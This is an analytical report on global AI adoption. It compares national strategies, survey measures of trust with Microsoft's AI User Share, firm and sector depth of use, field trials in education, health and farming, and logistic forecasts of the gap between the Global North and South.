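By mid-2026 only one of the world's 25 low-income countries, Rwanda, had published a national AI strategy. The World Bank found a dedicated AI agency in about a tenth of low-income countries, compared with 39% of high-income ones.

The lack of strategies suggests these governments have few officials to spare for AI, or more urgent problems. Without a strategy, they may also find it harder to coordinate ministries or attract donors. But the lack of a strategy can't explain why so few of their people use AI, because countries with more users, more technology companies and better-staffed ministries are also more likely to write one. Poverty could cause both.

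Kenya, a middle-income country, published an AI strategy in March 2025. Its AI User Share barely rose in the second half of that year, but that is too little time to judge the strategy. Kenya's earlier success with M-PESA didn't depend on a national plan for mobile money.

In a low-income country, the policies that matter most for AI may not be specific to it. The World Bank says the gains from AI depend on governments closing gaps in electricity, internet access, skills and the quality of institutions. Halving the price of mobile data could do more for AI use than publishing an AI strategy, and it would also benefit people who never use AI.

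## Whether public trust leads to use

Government promotion might also work indirectly, by making people trust AI. Microsoft's researchers report that about 67% of people in the UAE trust it, compared with 32% in the United States, and the share of people who use AI is also more than twice as high in the UAE. Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption* concludes that early government efforts created a trust that "enabled rapid adoption" once chatbots arrived. But Microsoft partly attributes the trust to "AI that actually works in daily transactions", which would mean that people in the UAE used AI before they came to trust it.

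### Where the 67% and 32% come from

Both figures come from Edelman, a public relations company that surveys trust every year and advises businesses on how to earn it. Its 2025 survey covered over 33,000 people in 28 countries, according to Zawya's *UAE is one of the highest countries in the world for trust*. According to Edelman's *Trust and the Crisis of Grievance* (2025), the company asked half of these people how much they trusted artificial intelligence on a nine-point scale, and counted anyone who chose one of the top four points as trusting it. With roughly 590 people asked in each country, each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the gap of 35 points is far too large to be chance.

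However, the UAE doesn't stand out in this survey the way it does in AI use. Six of the 28 countries scored above its 67%, including China at 72%, and six scored below the US, which was at 32%.

### What surveys mean by trust

Someone who says she trusts AI may mean that it works, that the companies and officials responsible for it behave well, or that it will do more good than harm. She can hold one of these beliefs without the others. She might use a chatbot to draft letters because it writes well, while suspecting that its maker misuses what she types and expecting her children to lose their jobs to AI. Only the belief that AI works gives her an obvious reason to use it.

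Survey results on attitudes toward AI vary a great deal with the question asked. Across the 28 countries Edelman surveyed, an average of 49% trusted AI and 56% trusted AI companies to do what is right, while 44% were comfortable with businesses using AI and 27% welcomed its growing use.

In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) separated these beliefs more carefully. They surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, with funding from the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. They measured trust with seven questions, including how willing people were to rely on information from an AI system or to share information about themselves with it. Other questions covered whether AI was accurate and whether it was safe. People generally rated its technical ability higher than its safety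 and ethics.

The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 65% of people in the UAE are willing to trust AI, close to Edelman's figure. The country's average trust score was 4.8 out of 7, one point above the American score. The two countries differed more on whether existing laws make AI safe, where the UAE scored 5.1 and the United States 3.4. Some of that difference may not reflect what people think, since criticising the government is riskier in the UAE.

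In the spring of 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life, a question closer to optimism than to trust. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans. South Korea's rapid growth in AI use fits that result, but its trust score of 4.1 was only about average.

### Trust compared with measured use

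If trust leads to use, countries that trusted AI more in late 2024 should have more users now. The table compares the trust scores from Gillespie and colleagues with the share of their respondents who said they used AI at least every few months, and with Microsoft's AI User Share for the first quarter of 2026. The last column gives the share of respondents with a university degree.

| Country | Trust score, out of 7 | Say they use AI | AI User Share | Respondents with a degree |
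|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 5.3 | 92% | 10.1% (regional average) | 78% |
| India | 5.2 | 92% | 17.6% | 87% |
| China | 5.0 | 89% | 16.4% | 76% |
| Egypt | 4.9 | 90% | 14.8% | 82% |
| UAE | 4.8 | 91% | 70.1% | 82% |
| South Africa | 4.6 | 83% | 23.1% | 46% |
| Norway | 4.4 | 71% | 48.6% | 61% |
| Brazil | 4.4 | 82% | 19.1% | 48% |
| Singapore | 4.3 | 73% | 63.4% | 58% |
| South Korea | 4.1 | 61% | 37.1% | 73% |
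| United States | 3.8 | 53% | 31.3% | 56% |
| Ireland | 3.7 | 56% | 48.4% | 53% |
| France | 3.5 | 51% | 47.8% | 47% |
| Japan | 3.5 | 50% | 22.5% | 57% |
| Finland | 3.2 | 55% | 29.5% | 35% |

People in Egypt and the UAE trust AI about equally, but the UAE's AI User Share is nearly five times Egypt's. France and Japan have the same low trust score, but France's share of users is twice Japan's. Norway has the highest trust score of any rich country in the survey, so its high AI use is consistent with trust being important.

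Across the 45 countries with both figures, the correlation between trust and AI User Share is −0.26, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Countries where people trust AI more tend to have a slightly smaller share of users. Microsoft's data for China and Nigeria are weak, and without those two countries the correlation is only −0.11. Without the UAE, which people usually cite to show that trust matters, it is −0.43.

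Trusting AI probably doesn't make people less likely to use it. Poorer countries tend to trust AI more, but they also have fewer computers and less internet access. It is fairer to compare only the 28 rich countries, where the correlation between trust and use is 0.37. Trust would then account for about 13% of the variation in use. Without Singapore, the correlation falls to 0.22.

Among these rich countries, each extra point of trust is associated with an AI User Share about 12 percentage points higher. The UAE scores one point higher on trust than the United States, so even if trust caused all of that difference, it would explain only about 12 of the 39 percentage points between their AI User Shares.

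Trust in late 2024 doesn't predict how fast use grew afterwards either. Its correlation with the percentage growth in AI User Share between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 is practically zero. Use grew by about a third in Japan and by 7% in Norway.

### Why the survey shows a much closer link

The survey's own measure of use has a correlation of 0.87 with trust across the same 45 countries. On that evidence, trust and use go together almost everywhere, and India and Nigeria rank highest in both.

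The main problem is that the people who answer online surveys don't represent the whole population. In India, 87% of respondents had a degree, a far higher share than among all Indian adults. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that their samples in poorer countries include too many graduates, and that those in China, Egypt and Nigeria also include too many city dwellers. Even in the UAE, where nearly everyone is online, KPMG's *97 percent of UAE residents now use AI* (2025) reports far higher use than Microsoft estimates.

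The gap between richer and poorer countries remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education. This adjustment helps with the surplus of graduates, but it can't supply the opinions of people who never go online. It also doesn't account for the possibility that people who join survey panels may be keener on technology than other graduates of the same age.

The true link between trust and use is probably weaker than in the survey but stronger than in Microsoft's data. Microsoft can miss AI use inside phone apps, and this missed use is probably most common in countries with high trust. The two sources also count different things, since the survey covered any AI tool that people used intentionally.

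### Whether youth or economic growth explains the trust

The UAE's population is much younger than America's, and young people are more likely to trust AI. In Edelman's 2025 survey, 57% of adults under 35 trusted it, compared with 38% of those aged 55 and over. But even if every adult in the UAE were under 35 and every adult in America were 55 or over, an age difference of that size would account for only 19 of the 35 points between the two countries' levels of trust.

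Trust in AI is higher in poorer countries, but within countries, people with high incomes were more likely to trust AI than people with low incomes (55% to 44%). Being poor therefore doesn't seem to make a person trust AI, and the higher trust in poorer countries may come from something that people in the same country share.

Economic growth is one possible explanation. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that attitudes in emerging economies partly reflect the importance of new technology to their development. People whose incomes have risen with each new technology have reason to welcome another. But South Africa's economy has barely grown for more than a decade, and its trust score is still higher than Singapore's. Nobody appears to have tested the growth explanation properly.

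### Whether trust or use comes first

Gillespie's team had asked some of the same questions in 17 countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Over the next two years, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.3 to 4.0 out of 7. In the United States, use at work rose from 37% to 66% and willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.2 to 3.9.

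So AI use can grow quickly while trust falls. But the researchers surveyed different people each time, and they didn't compare trust in generative AI, only in AI in general, in healthcare and in hiring. Americans might have become warier of hiring software while coming to trust ChatGPT.

Many people also use AI without trusting it. In the 2024 survey, 66% of respondents used AI at least every few months, and 54% were unwilling to trust it or unsure. These shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents were in both groups.

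Using AI can also change how much people trust it. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), a poll of about 1,000 people in each of five countries, was published with the advice that people need to discover AI's benefits through personal experience and their peers. But experience also teaches people that AI makes mistakes. In experiments from 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched a program make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't, even when it had beaten human forecasters.

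Those experiments suggest that confidence affects use when money depends on the choice. A Danish experiment is a better test for everyday use of chatbots. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations and showed some of them, chosen at random, experts' assessments of how useful ChatGPT would be in their jobs. This changed the workers' beliefs and plans but had little effect on whether they later used ChatGPT. The experiment concerned only the belief that AI works, in one rich country where half the workers surveyed had already tried the chatbot. No comparable experiment seems to exist for trust in AI companies or regulators, or for poorer countries.

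Gillespie and colleagues find a link between trust in AI and acceptance of it, and confidence in laws and institutions was most strongly linked to trust. But acceptance is an attitude, not use, and the researchers warn against treating the links as causes because all the answers came from one survey.

### What a user stands to lose

New M-PESA users had to hand over cash before they got anything in return, and they could lose their savings if the agent cheated them or the company failed. They could test the service with a small sum by sending it to a relative and asking whether it had arrived. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a message risks only a wasted minute, so they can try it without trusting it.

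Trust could matter much more for riskier tasks. If a woman saves time worth 50 cents each time she lets AI do a task, she should use it when her expected loss from errors, *p* × *L*, is less than 50 cents. Here *p* is how often she expects AI to get the task wrong, and *L* is what an error would cost her. The table shows the expected loss for someone who trusts AI and someone who doubts it, using invented costs.

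| Task | Cost of an error | Expected loss if she expects 2% errors | Expected loss if she expects 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a message | $1 | $0.02 | $0.10 |
| Ordering groceries through an AI agent | $10 | $0.20 | $1 |
| Choosing a medicine | $1,000 | $20 | $100 |

Both women should let AI draft the message but not choose the medicine, so trust affects only whether they use it for the groceries. If the nearest clinic is a day's journey away, though, medical advice might be worth $50 to them instead of 50 cents. The woman who trusts AI would then use it to choose a medicine, and the doubter still wouldn't. Trust may therefore matter most for the medical and legal advice that the World Bank hopes AI will bring to poor countries.

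People seem more cautious about relying on AI for their health. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% were willing to share information with a healthcare AI system, but only 48% were willing to rely on its output. People in the UAE are less cautious than most. According to Gulf Today's *UAE residents have deep faith in nation's doctors, healthcare facilities* (2026), 59% of the people Edelman surveyed there use AI to manage their health, compared with an average of 35% across 16 countries. Trust and use go together here, though both figures are self-reported.

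Bad medical advice is also harder to detect than a missing payment. A parent whose child recovers may never learn that the chatbot was wrong, so she could trust a bad service for years.

AI agents that spend money carry a risk more like M-PESA's. Governments can reduce that risk without changing anyone's opinion of AI, as Kenya's central bank reduced it for M-PESA's customers. If AI companies had to refund all but $1 of a mistaken grocery order, the doubter's expected loss would fall from $1 to 10 cents, and she too would have reason to use the agent.

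## From having users to changing firms and public services

An M-PESA transfer does most of what the sender wanted once it arrives, but a chatbot's answer is of little use until someone acts on it. In a firm or clinic, acting on it often requires several other people to change what they do.

Suppose a clerk spends a fifth of her day writing, and a chatbot cuts that time by 40%, as it did for office workers in one experiment. That frees 8% of her day. The firm gains nothing if her manager gives her no other work, and customers get their orders no sooner if each one still waits three days for a signature. The firm could let the clerk approve small orders herself, but it would have to rewrite its rules and accept some mistakes. American factory owners faced a similar choice when they bought electric motors but left the machines where they were.

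Many firms in rich countries seem to be at this stage. According to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, about 70% of firms in America, Britain, Germany and Australia use AI, but its effects on employment and productivity are still small. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares large American companies in the same sector and year and finds clearly higher profit margins only where AI is deeply integrated. That may be partly because profitable companies can better afford to integrate it.

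### How deeply firms in seven countries use AI

*Adopting Fast and Slow*, by Davies, Francis and colleagues at the World Bank, analyzes the bank's 2026 survey of 1,355 firms in India, 777 in Nigeria, 603 in Mexico, 392 in the United States, 360 each in Kenya and Thailand, and 358 in Jordan. On average, 20% of firms in the six developing countries use chatbots, compared with 34% in the United States. For AI agents and automated processes, which usually require more changes to how a firm works, the figures are 10% and 24%.

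Both gaps are 14 percentage points, but the second is proportionally larger. The table shows the rate in the six developing countries as a share of the American rate.

| Firms | Chatbots | Agents or automated processes |
|---|---|---|
| All firms surveyed | 59% | 42% |
| 5 to 19 workers | 71% | 57% |
| 20 or more workers | 53% | 33% |

If chatbots roughly represent reach and agents represent depth, developing countries are further behind in depth, especially among larger firms.

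The World Bank also scored firms on an index of how sophisticated their AI use is. A firm gets credit for using AI at all; for using agents, automated processes or AI-driven robots; for applying AI to advanced tasks or several parts of the business; and for having a customised system. Larger firms in the developing countries are 24 percentage points behind American ones in using any AI and 48 points behind on the index.

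Depth looks twice as unequal as reach in that comparison because the scales differ. The index gives larger American firms a score of 100, although only about half of them use chatbots. If their chatbot use were also set at 100, larger firms in the developing countries would score 53 for chatbot use, almost the same as their 52 on the index. The figures for agents are therefore better evidence that depth lags further behind than reach.

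Firms use AI to look things up, write and translate, and many also use it to answer customers or analyse data. They can do most of these things without changing anyone's job. Good management seems to help firms adopt AI. Firms with better than average management practices were about 17 percentage points more likely to use it than other firms in the same country and sector.

These survey figures are imprecise. The 34% for the United States comes from 392 firms, so its margin of error is about five points, and the margins for each size of firm are wider. In India, interviewers telephoned firms in March and April 2026 and reached 1,355 of the 10,479 that had answered an earlier survey (World Bank, 2026). Firms interested in AI may have been more willing to talk about it. The survey also leaves out farms and firms with fewer than five workers, and none of the seven countries it covers is low-income.

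### Whether institutions explain the difference

The Milken Institute's *Examining the Gap Between AI Use and Impact* offers an explanation for why firms use AI more deeply in some countries than in others. The American think tank compared its ratings of how attractive countries are to investors with surveys that the research firm Strand Partners ran with Amazon Web Services, which sells AI to businesses. In those surveys, 35% of firms in India and 38% in Mexico used AI, not far below Europe's 42%. But the share of firms that had moved beyond basic uses ranged from about 5% to 22% across the countries compared. It was about a fifth in Belgium, Ireland and Britain, and a tenth in Greece and Poland.

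A country's score for institutions, which covers matters such as corruption and how well the government works, accounts for 71.6% of the variation in use beyond the basics. Institutions might matter because a firm that can't enforce a contract may hesitate to let a supplier's AI handle its orders.

The calculation rests on only about 18 countries. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. The institute also tried five categories of rating and highlighted the one that fitted best, which tends to exaggerate the result. Countries with good institutions are also usually rich, and the calculation doesn't separate the two.

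Research on European workers suggests that training may help people use AI in the jobs it suits. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) examines whether people in 35 countries whose jobs suit AI are the ones using it. In countries with high use they are, but in Romania and Portugal they are hardly more likely to use AI than anyone else. Among countries with similar use of digital technology, the link is stronger where more employers train their staff, and income seems to matter less. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because the difference between occupations can't be large in a country where hardly anyone uses AI.

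### Coursework, coding and personal use

What people use Claude for is another indication of how deeply they have adopted AI. Appel and colleagues found that conversations lean towards coursework in poorer countries and personal use in richer ones, and Anthropic notes a similar pattern in Microsoft's research.

India only partly fits this pattern. Anthropic classifies 20.9% of Indian conversations with Claude as coursework, barely above the 19.3% worldwide. Personal use is lower, at 27.8% against 34.7%, and work is higher, at 51.3% against 46%. Much of that work is programming. Over half of Indian use was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide. Appel and colleagues found that coding makes up a larger share of conversations in countries that use Claude less, while use in the leading countries is more varied.

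In rich countries, people also use Claude outside work and study. Anthropic (2026) reports that the personal share of conversations rises from about 35% on weekdays to nearly 50% at weekends, when more people ask about their health, investments or feelings. The rise is largest in high-income countries.

According to Anthropic, people in countries with less use hand whole tasks to Claude more often, while those in countries with more use tend to work through a task with it. Handing over a whole task isn't necessarily deeper use, since a student can have Claude write an entire essay without changing how the school teaches. Anthropic also estimates that Claude cuts the average Indian user's task from 3.8 hours to 14.8 minutes, a larger saving than the world average of 3.1 hours to 15.4 minutes. These times are Claude's estimates from the conversations, not measurements.

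Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, used the same kind of data to estimate how much of AI's benefit goes to well-paid occupations. They ranked each country's workers from the worst-paid occupation to the best-paid and calculated an index of how concentrated the benefit is at the top. The index would be 0.98 if the best-paid 2% of workers shared all the benefit equally, and 0.5 if the best-paid half did. It is 0.98 for Tanzania and 0.49 for the United States.

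The index probably exaggerates how few kinds of people use AI in Tanzania. It assigns each conversation to an occupation based on what the conversation is about, not on the user's job. Help with coursework counts as a teacher's task even when a student asks for it, so a country where many users are students can look as if only professionals benefit.

The data can't yet show that AI use in poorer countries is broadening, though Fan and Nguyen also suggest that the benefits are spreading to more occupations. The index fell in 32 of 108 countries between August and November 2025 and in 53 of 110 over the next three months, but about half the countries would see a fall by chance alone.

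### AI advice for small businesses in Kenya

Field trials give better evidence of what AI changes, because researchers can compare people who were offered a tool with similar people who weren't. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Nicholas Otis, Rowan Clarke and colleagues studied 640 small business owners in Kenya. They randomly gave some owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the others a standard business guide, then tracked revenues and profits for five months.

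On average, the AI adviser made no clear difference. Owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial did about 15% better with it, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. Both groups asked for advice, so counting users would not have revealed this difference.

The World Bank attributes the difference to how owners used the answers. The stronger owners asked follow-up questions until the advice fitted their business, while the weaker ones more often followed generic advice that didn't suit them. A price cut, for example, can increase a busy shop's sales but wipe out a struggling shop's profit. M-PESA didn't depend on its users' judgement in this way, since a transfer is worth the same whether or not the sender is good at business.

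Training and information can help firms use AI better. In Czechia, a programme of training, advice from other firms and exposure to different tools raised AI adoption by 26% and helped firms grow. In another trial, researchers told start-ups in middle- and high-income countries how other firms had used AI successfully. Adoption rose by 44%, and revenues almost doubled. Start-ups with little revenue can double it by winning a few customers, so established firms are unlikely to see the same result. But information is much cheaper to provide than electricity or a phone network.

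### Tutoring in Nigeria and elsewhere

In 2024, Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank tested AI tutoring in Benin City, Nigeria. For six weeks, secondary school students attended after-school English lessons where they used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot with a teacher's guidance. The researchers randomly chose which interested students could attend.

The students who attended scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the trial's own test, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. That test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which the other students had less chance to learn. On the school's end-of-year exam, the gain was 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move the same student to about the 58th percentile. The other students got no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of more time with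 a teacher.

The average effect is smaller across the trials the World Bank reviewed in China, Ghana, Nigeria, Türkiye and the United States. Thirty sessions raised scores by about 0.12 standard deviations, which the Bank equates to at least half a year of school. Some results were close to zero or slightly negative. The Bank warns that published results from small pilots may overstate what a larger programme would achieve.

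AI can also make students learn less. In a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave one group an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice. These students solved 48% more of the practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on an exam they took without it. Counting users or finished homework would have missed this harm. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided it.

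In Brazil, by contrast, the benefit came from a change in what teachers did. Software marked students' practice essays, and teachers spent the time it saved discussing structure and argument with them. The students did better on a college entrance exam.

### Clinics in Nigeria, Kenya and Bangladesh

A Nigerian study by Jason Abaluck and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell whether AI is helping. Health workers at two clinics wrote a plan for each patient, read an AI model's comments and revised the plan if they wished. Doctors at the clinics then examined the same patients and judged the plans without knowing which ones the AI had influenced.

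The health workers liked the advice, and doctors elsewhere who read the notes preferred the revised plans. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The World Bank reports that the model didn't reliably spot missed diagnoses and that health workers had trouble telling good advice from bad. The model had only the health worker's notes to work with, so it couldn't take into account symptoms she had missed.

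The Bank also describes an AI tool in Nigeria that recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had learned medical habits from high-income countries. Unnecessary tests cost money and can lead to unnecessary treatment. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a test detects all 20 but also wrongly flags 5% of the healthy patients. Testing all 1,000 would produce 69 positive results, 49 of them wrong. A doctor who tests only patients with symptoms would get far fewer false positives.

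In a clinical trial in Kenya, an AI model that sent health workers alerts and feedback improved their records and led them to follow treatment guidelines more closely, but it didn't significantly improve patients' health. In Rwanda, researchers wanted to see whether AI could listen to consultations and decide which patients needed a referral, but nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete.

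AI has had better results in screening for a single disease. In Bangladesh, clinics that used AI to read photographs of diabetic patients' eyes screened 39.5% more people a day. In Rwanda, patients were 30.1% more likely to follow a referral when AI read the image than when they had to wait for a person to read it. The AI changed who could do the screening and when patients heard the result, so fewer had to wait for a specialist.

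A good screening tool isn't always worth its cost. Indian government analysts found that AI read chest X-rays for tuberculosis more accurately and cheaply than radiologists. At temporary screening camps in Nigeria, using portable X-ray machines with AI as well as asking about symptoms found only eight more cases than asking about symptoms alone, and raised costs considerably. AI replaced an expensive step in the Indian clinics, which already took X-rays, but the Nigerian camps had to add X-rays to use it.

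### Weather forecasts in Telangana

Farmers in the Indian state of Telangana must decide what to plant before they know when the monsoon will come. Fiona Burlig and colleagues randomly divided 250 villages into groups that received a long-range forecast of the monsoon's arrival, an offer of insurance or neither. Farmers who heard that the rains would come earlier than they had expected spent up to a third more on their farms. Some of those who got bad news planted less and had up to $560 more in net savings, according to the World Bank.

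The Bank calls this an AI forecast, but that is a loose use of the term. The method relies on early signs of the monsoon in temperature and humidity, and has little in common with a chatbot. But the trial does show that a forecast can be valuable when it arrives in time to change a decision, as this one would have been much less useful after planting.

Other farming services report larger gains on weaker evidence. Users of iSDA's Virtual Agronomist, which gives advice for individual plots in seven African countries, had yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbours who didn't use it. But farmers chose whether to join, so those who did may already have been better farmers or had more money for fertiliser.

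### Whether a lead in users counts as leapfrogging

A country can have many AI users and still trail others in how deeply it uses AI. The United Arab Emirates has the highest share of AI users in the world but uses Claude less than expected for its wealth. Formal firms in Nigeria report using AI about as often as American firms, although some of the Nigerian firms still keep their accounts by hand. No poor country leads the world in its share of AI users yet, but one could without its firms, schools or clinics working much better.

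A government could also use AI to improve its courts, tax offices and clinics without its country rising much in the rankings of AI User Share. Kenya's courts, for example, use an algorithm to help assign more than 10,000 cases a year to over 1,500 mediators, and the World Bank reports that this has made successful mediation more likely. The people in those disputes benefit without using AI themselves, so they don't count towards Kenya's AI User Share.

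A lead in users could reasonably be called leapfrogging in mobile payments. With AI, the word fits better when a country uses the technology for something that required scarce experts or older systems in richer countries. A clinic in Bangladesh that uses AI to screen patients without waiting for an eye specialist has skipped a stage. Bangladesh would overtake a richer country if its patients were also diagnosed and treated sooner than patients there.

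Depth of use also deserves more weight because Comin and Mestieri found that, in the twentieth century, differences in how intensively countries used technologies did more to widen income gaps than late adoption did. Nobody appears to have ranked countries by what AI has changed in their firms and public services. For eye disease, such a ranking would require data on how long people with diabetes in Dhaka and Manchester wait for an examination and treatment, before and after clinics start using AI.

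## What unequal speeds mean for forecasts

Forecasting how a technology will spread requires measuring the same thing at several dates. Nobody has repeated measurements of how AI changes firms or clinics, but Microsoft's AI User Share has four estimates, from the first half of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026.

New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve. Few people use the technology at first, then many take it up within a short time, and growth slows once most of those who want it and can get it already have it. Forecasters often use the logistic curve to describe this path:

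share of users = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*))).

Here *t* is the date, *K* is the ceiling (the share at which growth stops), *r* is the speed, and *m* is the date when use reaches half the ceiling. *m* stands in for the start date because, at the same speed, a technology that arrives later in a country also reaches its halfway point later.

### Why early data say little about the ceiling

On a logistic curve, the number of users grows at a rate of

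*r* × (1 − share / *K*).

A high speed with a low ceiling can therefore give the same growth as a low speed with a high ceiling. In the Global South, AI User Share rose from 13.1% to 16.2% in about a year, growth of a little over 5% a quarter. A speed of 0.062 with a ceiling of 100% produces that growth, and so does a speed of 0.099 with a ceiling of about 32%. Over that year, the two curves differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, the smallest difference Microsoft reports. By 2036, the first would be at 70% and the second at 31%.

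A country's adoption ceiling can be seen only once its growth slows. Growth in the United Arab Emirates has not clearly slowed yet. Adoption there rose another 3.2 percentage points in the second quarter of 2026, to 73.3%. Singapore's quarterly gain fell from 2.5 points to 0.9, and Norway's fell from 2.2 to 0.8. Both countries may be nearing a ceiling, but growth slowed worldwide that quarter, so it is too early to tell.

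A bend could also come from how AI use is measured. If people move from chatbots' own websites to assistants inside messaging apps, AI User Share could level off while AI use keeps growing.

### How the gap can widen between nearly parallel curves

The table shows Microsoft's estimates for the Global North and South. The first three pairs come from Microsoft, and RYT9 reported the fourth.

| Period | North | South | Gap, in percentage points | Ratio | Gap, in log-odds |
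|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 | 0.68 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 | 0.69 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 | 0.73 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 | 0.74 |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of users divided by non-users. In the latest quarter, they were ln(16.2 / 83.8), or −1.64, for the South and −0.91 for the North. Log-odds turn a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% into a straight line whose slope is the speed, so two places with the same speed stay the same distance apart in log-odds even while the gap in percentage points changes.

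Descriptions of the gap depend heavily on the unit. Microsoft says adoption in the North was growing "more than twice as fast" as in the South in early 2026. That is true in percentage points (2.8 against 1.3), but the number of users grew by about 11% in the North and 9% in the South. IT之家 reported the latest worldwide rise, from 17.8% to 18.8%, as growth of about 1%, but a rise of one percentage point here means nearly 6% more users.

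Over the whole period, log-odds rose by 0.31 in the North and 0.25 in the South, so the South was about a fifth slower. Most of that difference arose in the first quarter of 2026, and the two speeds were almost equal in the second quarter.

If both now continued at a speed of 0.07 a quarter, midway between their speeds so far, the gap would keep widening until around the end of 2030. It would then be about 18 points, with 59% of people using AI in the North and 41% in the South. After that it would shrink, because the North would have fewer people left to adopt AI while the South was still in the steep part of its curve. So several more years of a widening gap would not show that the South was failing to catch up.

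This depends on adoption being able to reach 100% in both the North and the South. If current internet access were the limit instead, adoption would stop at 90.1% in the North and 65.7% in the South, leaving a permanent gap of 24 points. The data so far fit both possibilities.

### When the South could reach the North's current level

The South has to gain 12.6 points to reach 28.8%, the North's current level. Microsoft treats its estimate for the first half of 2025 as a figure for June, so the South gained its last 3.1 points in four quarters, or 0.775 points a quarter. If that rate held, the South would need 12.6 / 0.775, or about 16 quarters, and would reach 28.8% in mid-2030.

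If adoption follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the South has 0.738 of log-odds to make up and has been gaining 0.062 a quarter. At that rate, it would close the gap in about 12 quarters, in mid-2029. That is sooner than on a straight line because a logistic curve steepens until it reaches half its ceiling.

With a lower ceiling *K*, ln(share / (*K* − share)) replaces the log-odds, and the speed has to be recalculated. Microsoft lists internet access (65.7%) and digital skills (48.2%) as possible limits for the South.

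| Ceiling assumed for the South | Forecast for the second quarter of 2027 | Forecast for the second quarter of 2036 | Quarters until it reaches 28.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (straight line) | 19.3% | 47% | 16 |
| 100% | 19.9% | 70% | 12 |
| 65.7%, internet access | 19.8% | 55% | 13 |
| 48.2%, digital skills | 19.6% | 44% | 14 |
| 31.7%, skills among internet users only | 19.3% | 31% | 23 |

The last row is included because Microsoft's source for the skills figure describes the skills of internet users. If 48.2% is a share of people online, only about 32% of the population is both online and skilled. With that ceiling, the South would take almost six years to reach 28.8%. It would never reach that level if the ceiling were any lower than 28.8%.

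The five forecasts range from 31% to 70% for 2036, but they differ by at most 0.6 percentage points for next year, so waiting a year would do little to show which is right.

Internet access and digital skills limit AI adoption, but both can improve. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to take part in the AI economy, and the ceiling on adoption rises with each person who gets them. People can also use a voice service without the skills that surveys of internet users ask about. But treating internet access as the ceiling means assuming that everyone online will eventually use AI, which is optimistic. With today's internet access, the South would need about 44% of its internet users to use AI just to reach 28.8%, compared with 25% of them now.

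The dates are uncertain too. The first two estimates each cover half a year, and the last two each cover a quarter. If each estimate describes the middle of its period, the South's 3.1-point gain took four and a half quarters, not four. The straight line then gives 18 quarters instead of 16, and the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% gives 13 instead of 12.

The choice of which months to extrapolate affects the forecast more than internet access does. On that logistic curve, the South would need 17 quarters at its speed in the second half of 2025, 7 at its speed in the first quarter of 2026, and 12 at its latest speed. Internet access changed the answer by only one quarter.

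If the North and the South both keep to their average adoption speeds over the past year, about half of the North's working-age people will be using AI by the time the South reaches the North's current level of 28.8%.

### How a forecast from January 2026 would have done

In January 2026, Microsoft published its figures for the second half of 2025. Forecasters then had two estimates for each group, enough to draw a line or, if they assumed a ceiling, a logistic curve.

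| Forecast for the second quarter of 2026 | North | South | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 26.5% | 15.1% | 11.4 |
| Logistic curve, ceiling of 100% | 26.6% | 15.2% | 11.4 |
| Microsoft's estimate | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

Both methods miss by nearly the same amount, so choosing the right curve would not have helped. Adoption sped up, and the North and South each gained more than twice as many points in those two quarters as the straight line predicted. The uneven periods explain only a small part of the miss. Adjusting for them would raise the North's predicted gain from 1.8 to about 2.3 points, but its actual gain was 4.1.

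A forecast would therefore have needed a range wide enough to include growth doubling within months. The figure of 12 quarters above is similarly uncertain because it rests on one year of data.

### Anthropic's forecast for American states

In January 2026, Anthropic estimated that American states could reach roughly equal use of Claude per person in two to five years if the changes between August and November 2025 continued. That would be about ten times as fast as the spread of economically important technologies in the twentieth century, which took around half a century to reach the whole country.

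The estimate comes from the model in which the gap between each state's usage index and 1, measured in logarithms, shrinks by a fixed proportion each quarter. "Roughly equal" means that 90% of this gap has closed. If β, the share of the gap left after each quarter, is 0.77 (the simple estimate), this takes ln(0.1) / ln(0.77), or about nine quarters. If β is 0.89 (the estimate corrected for random error), it takes about 20. Anthropic warned that three months of data could not rule out a much slower pace.

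It also made a simpler extrapolation using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every state uses Claude equally and rises with inequality. The coefficient had fallen from 0.37 to 0.32 in three months. If it kept falling by 0.05 every quarter, the states would reach equal use in roughly two years.

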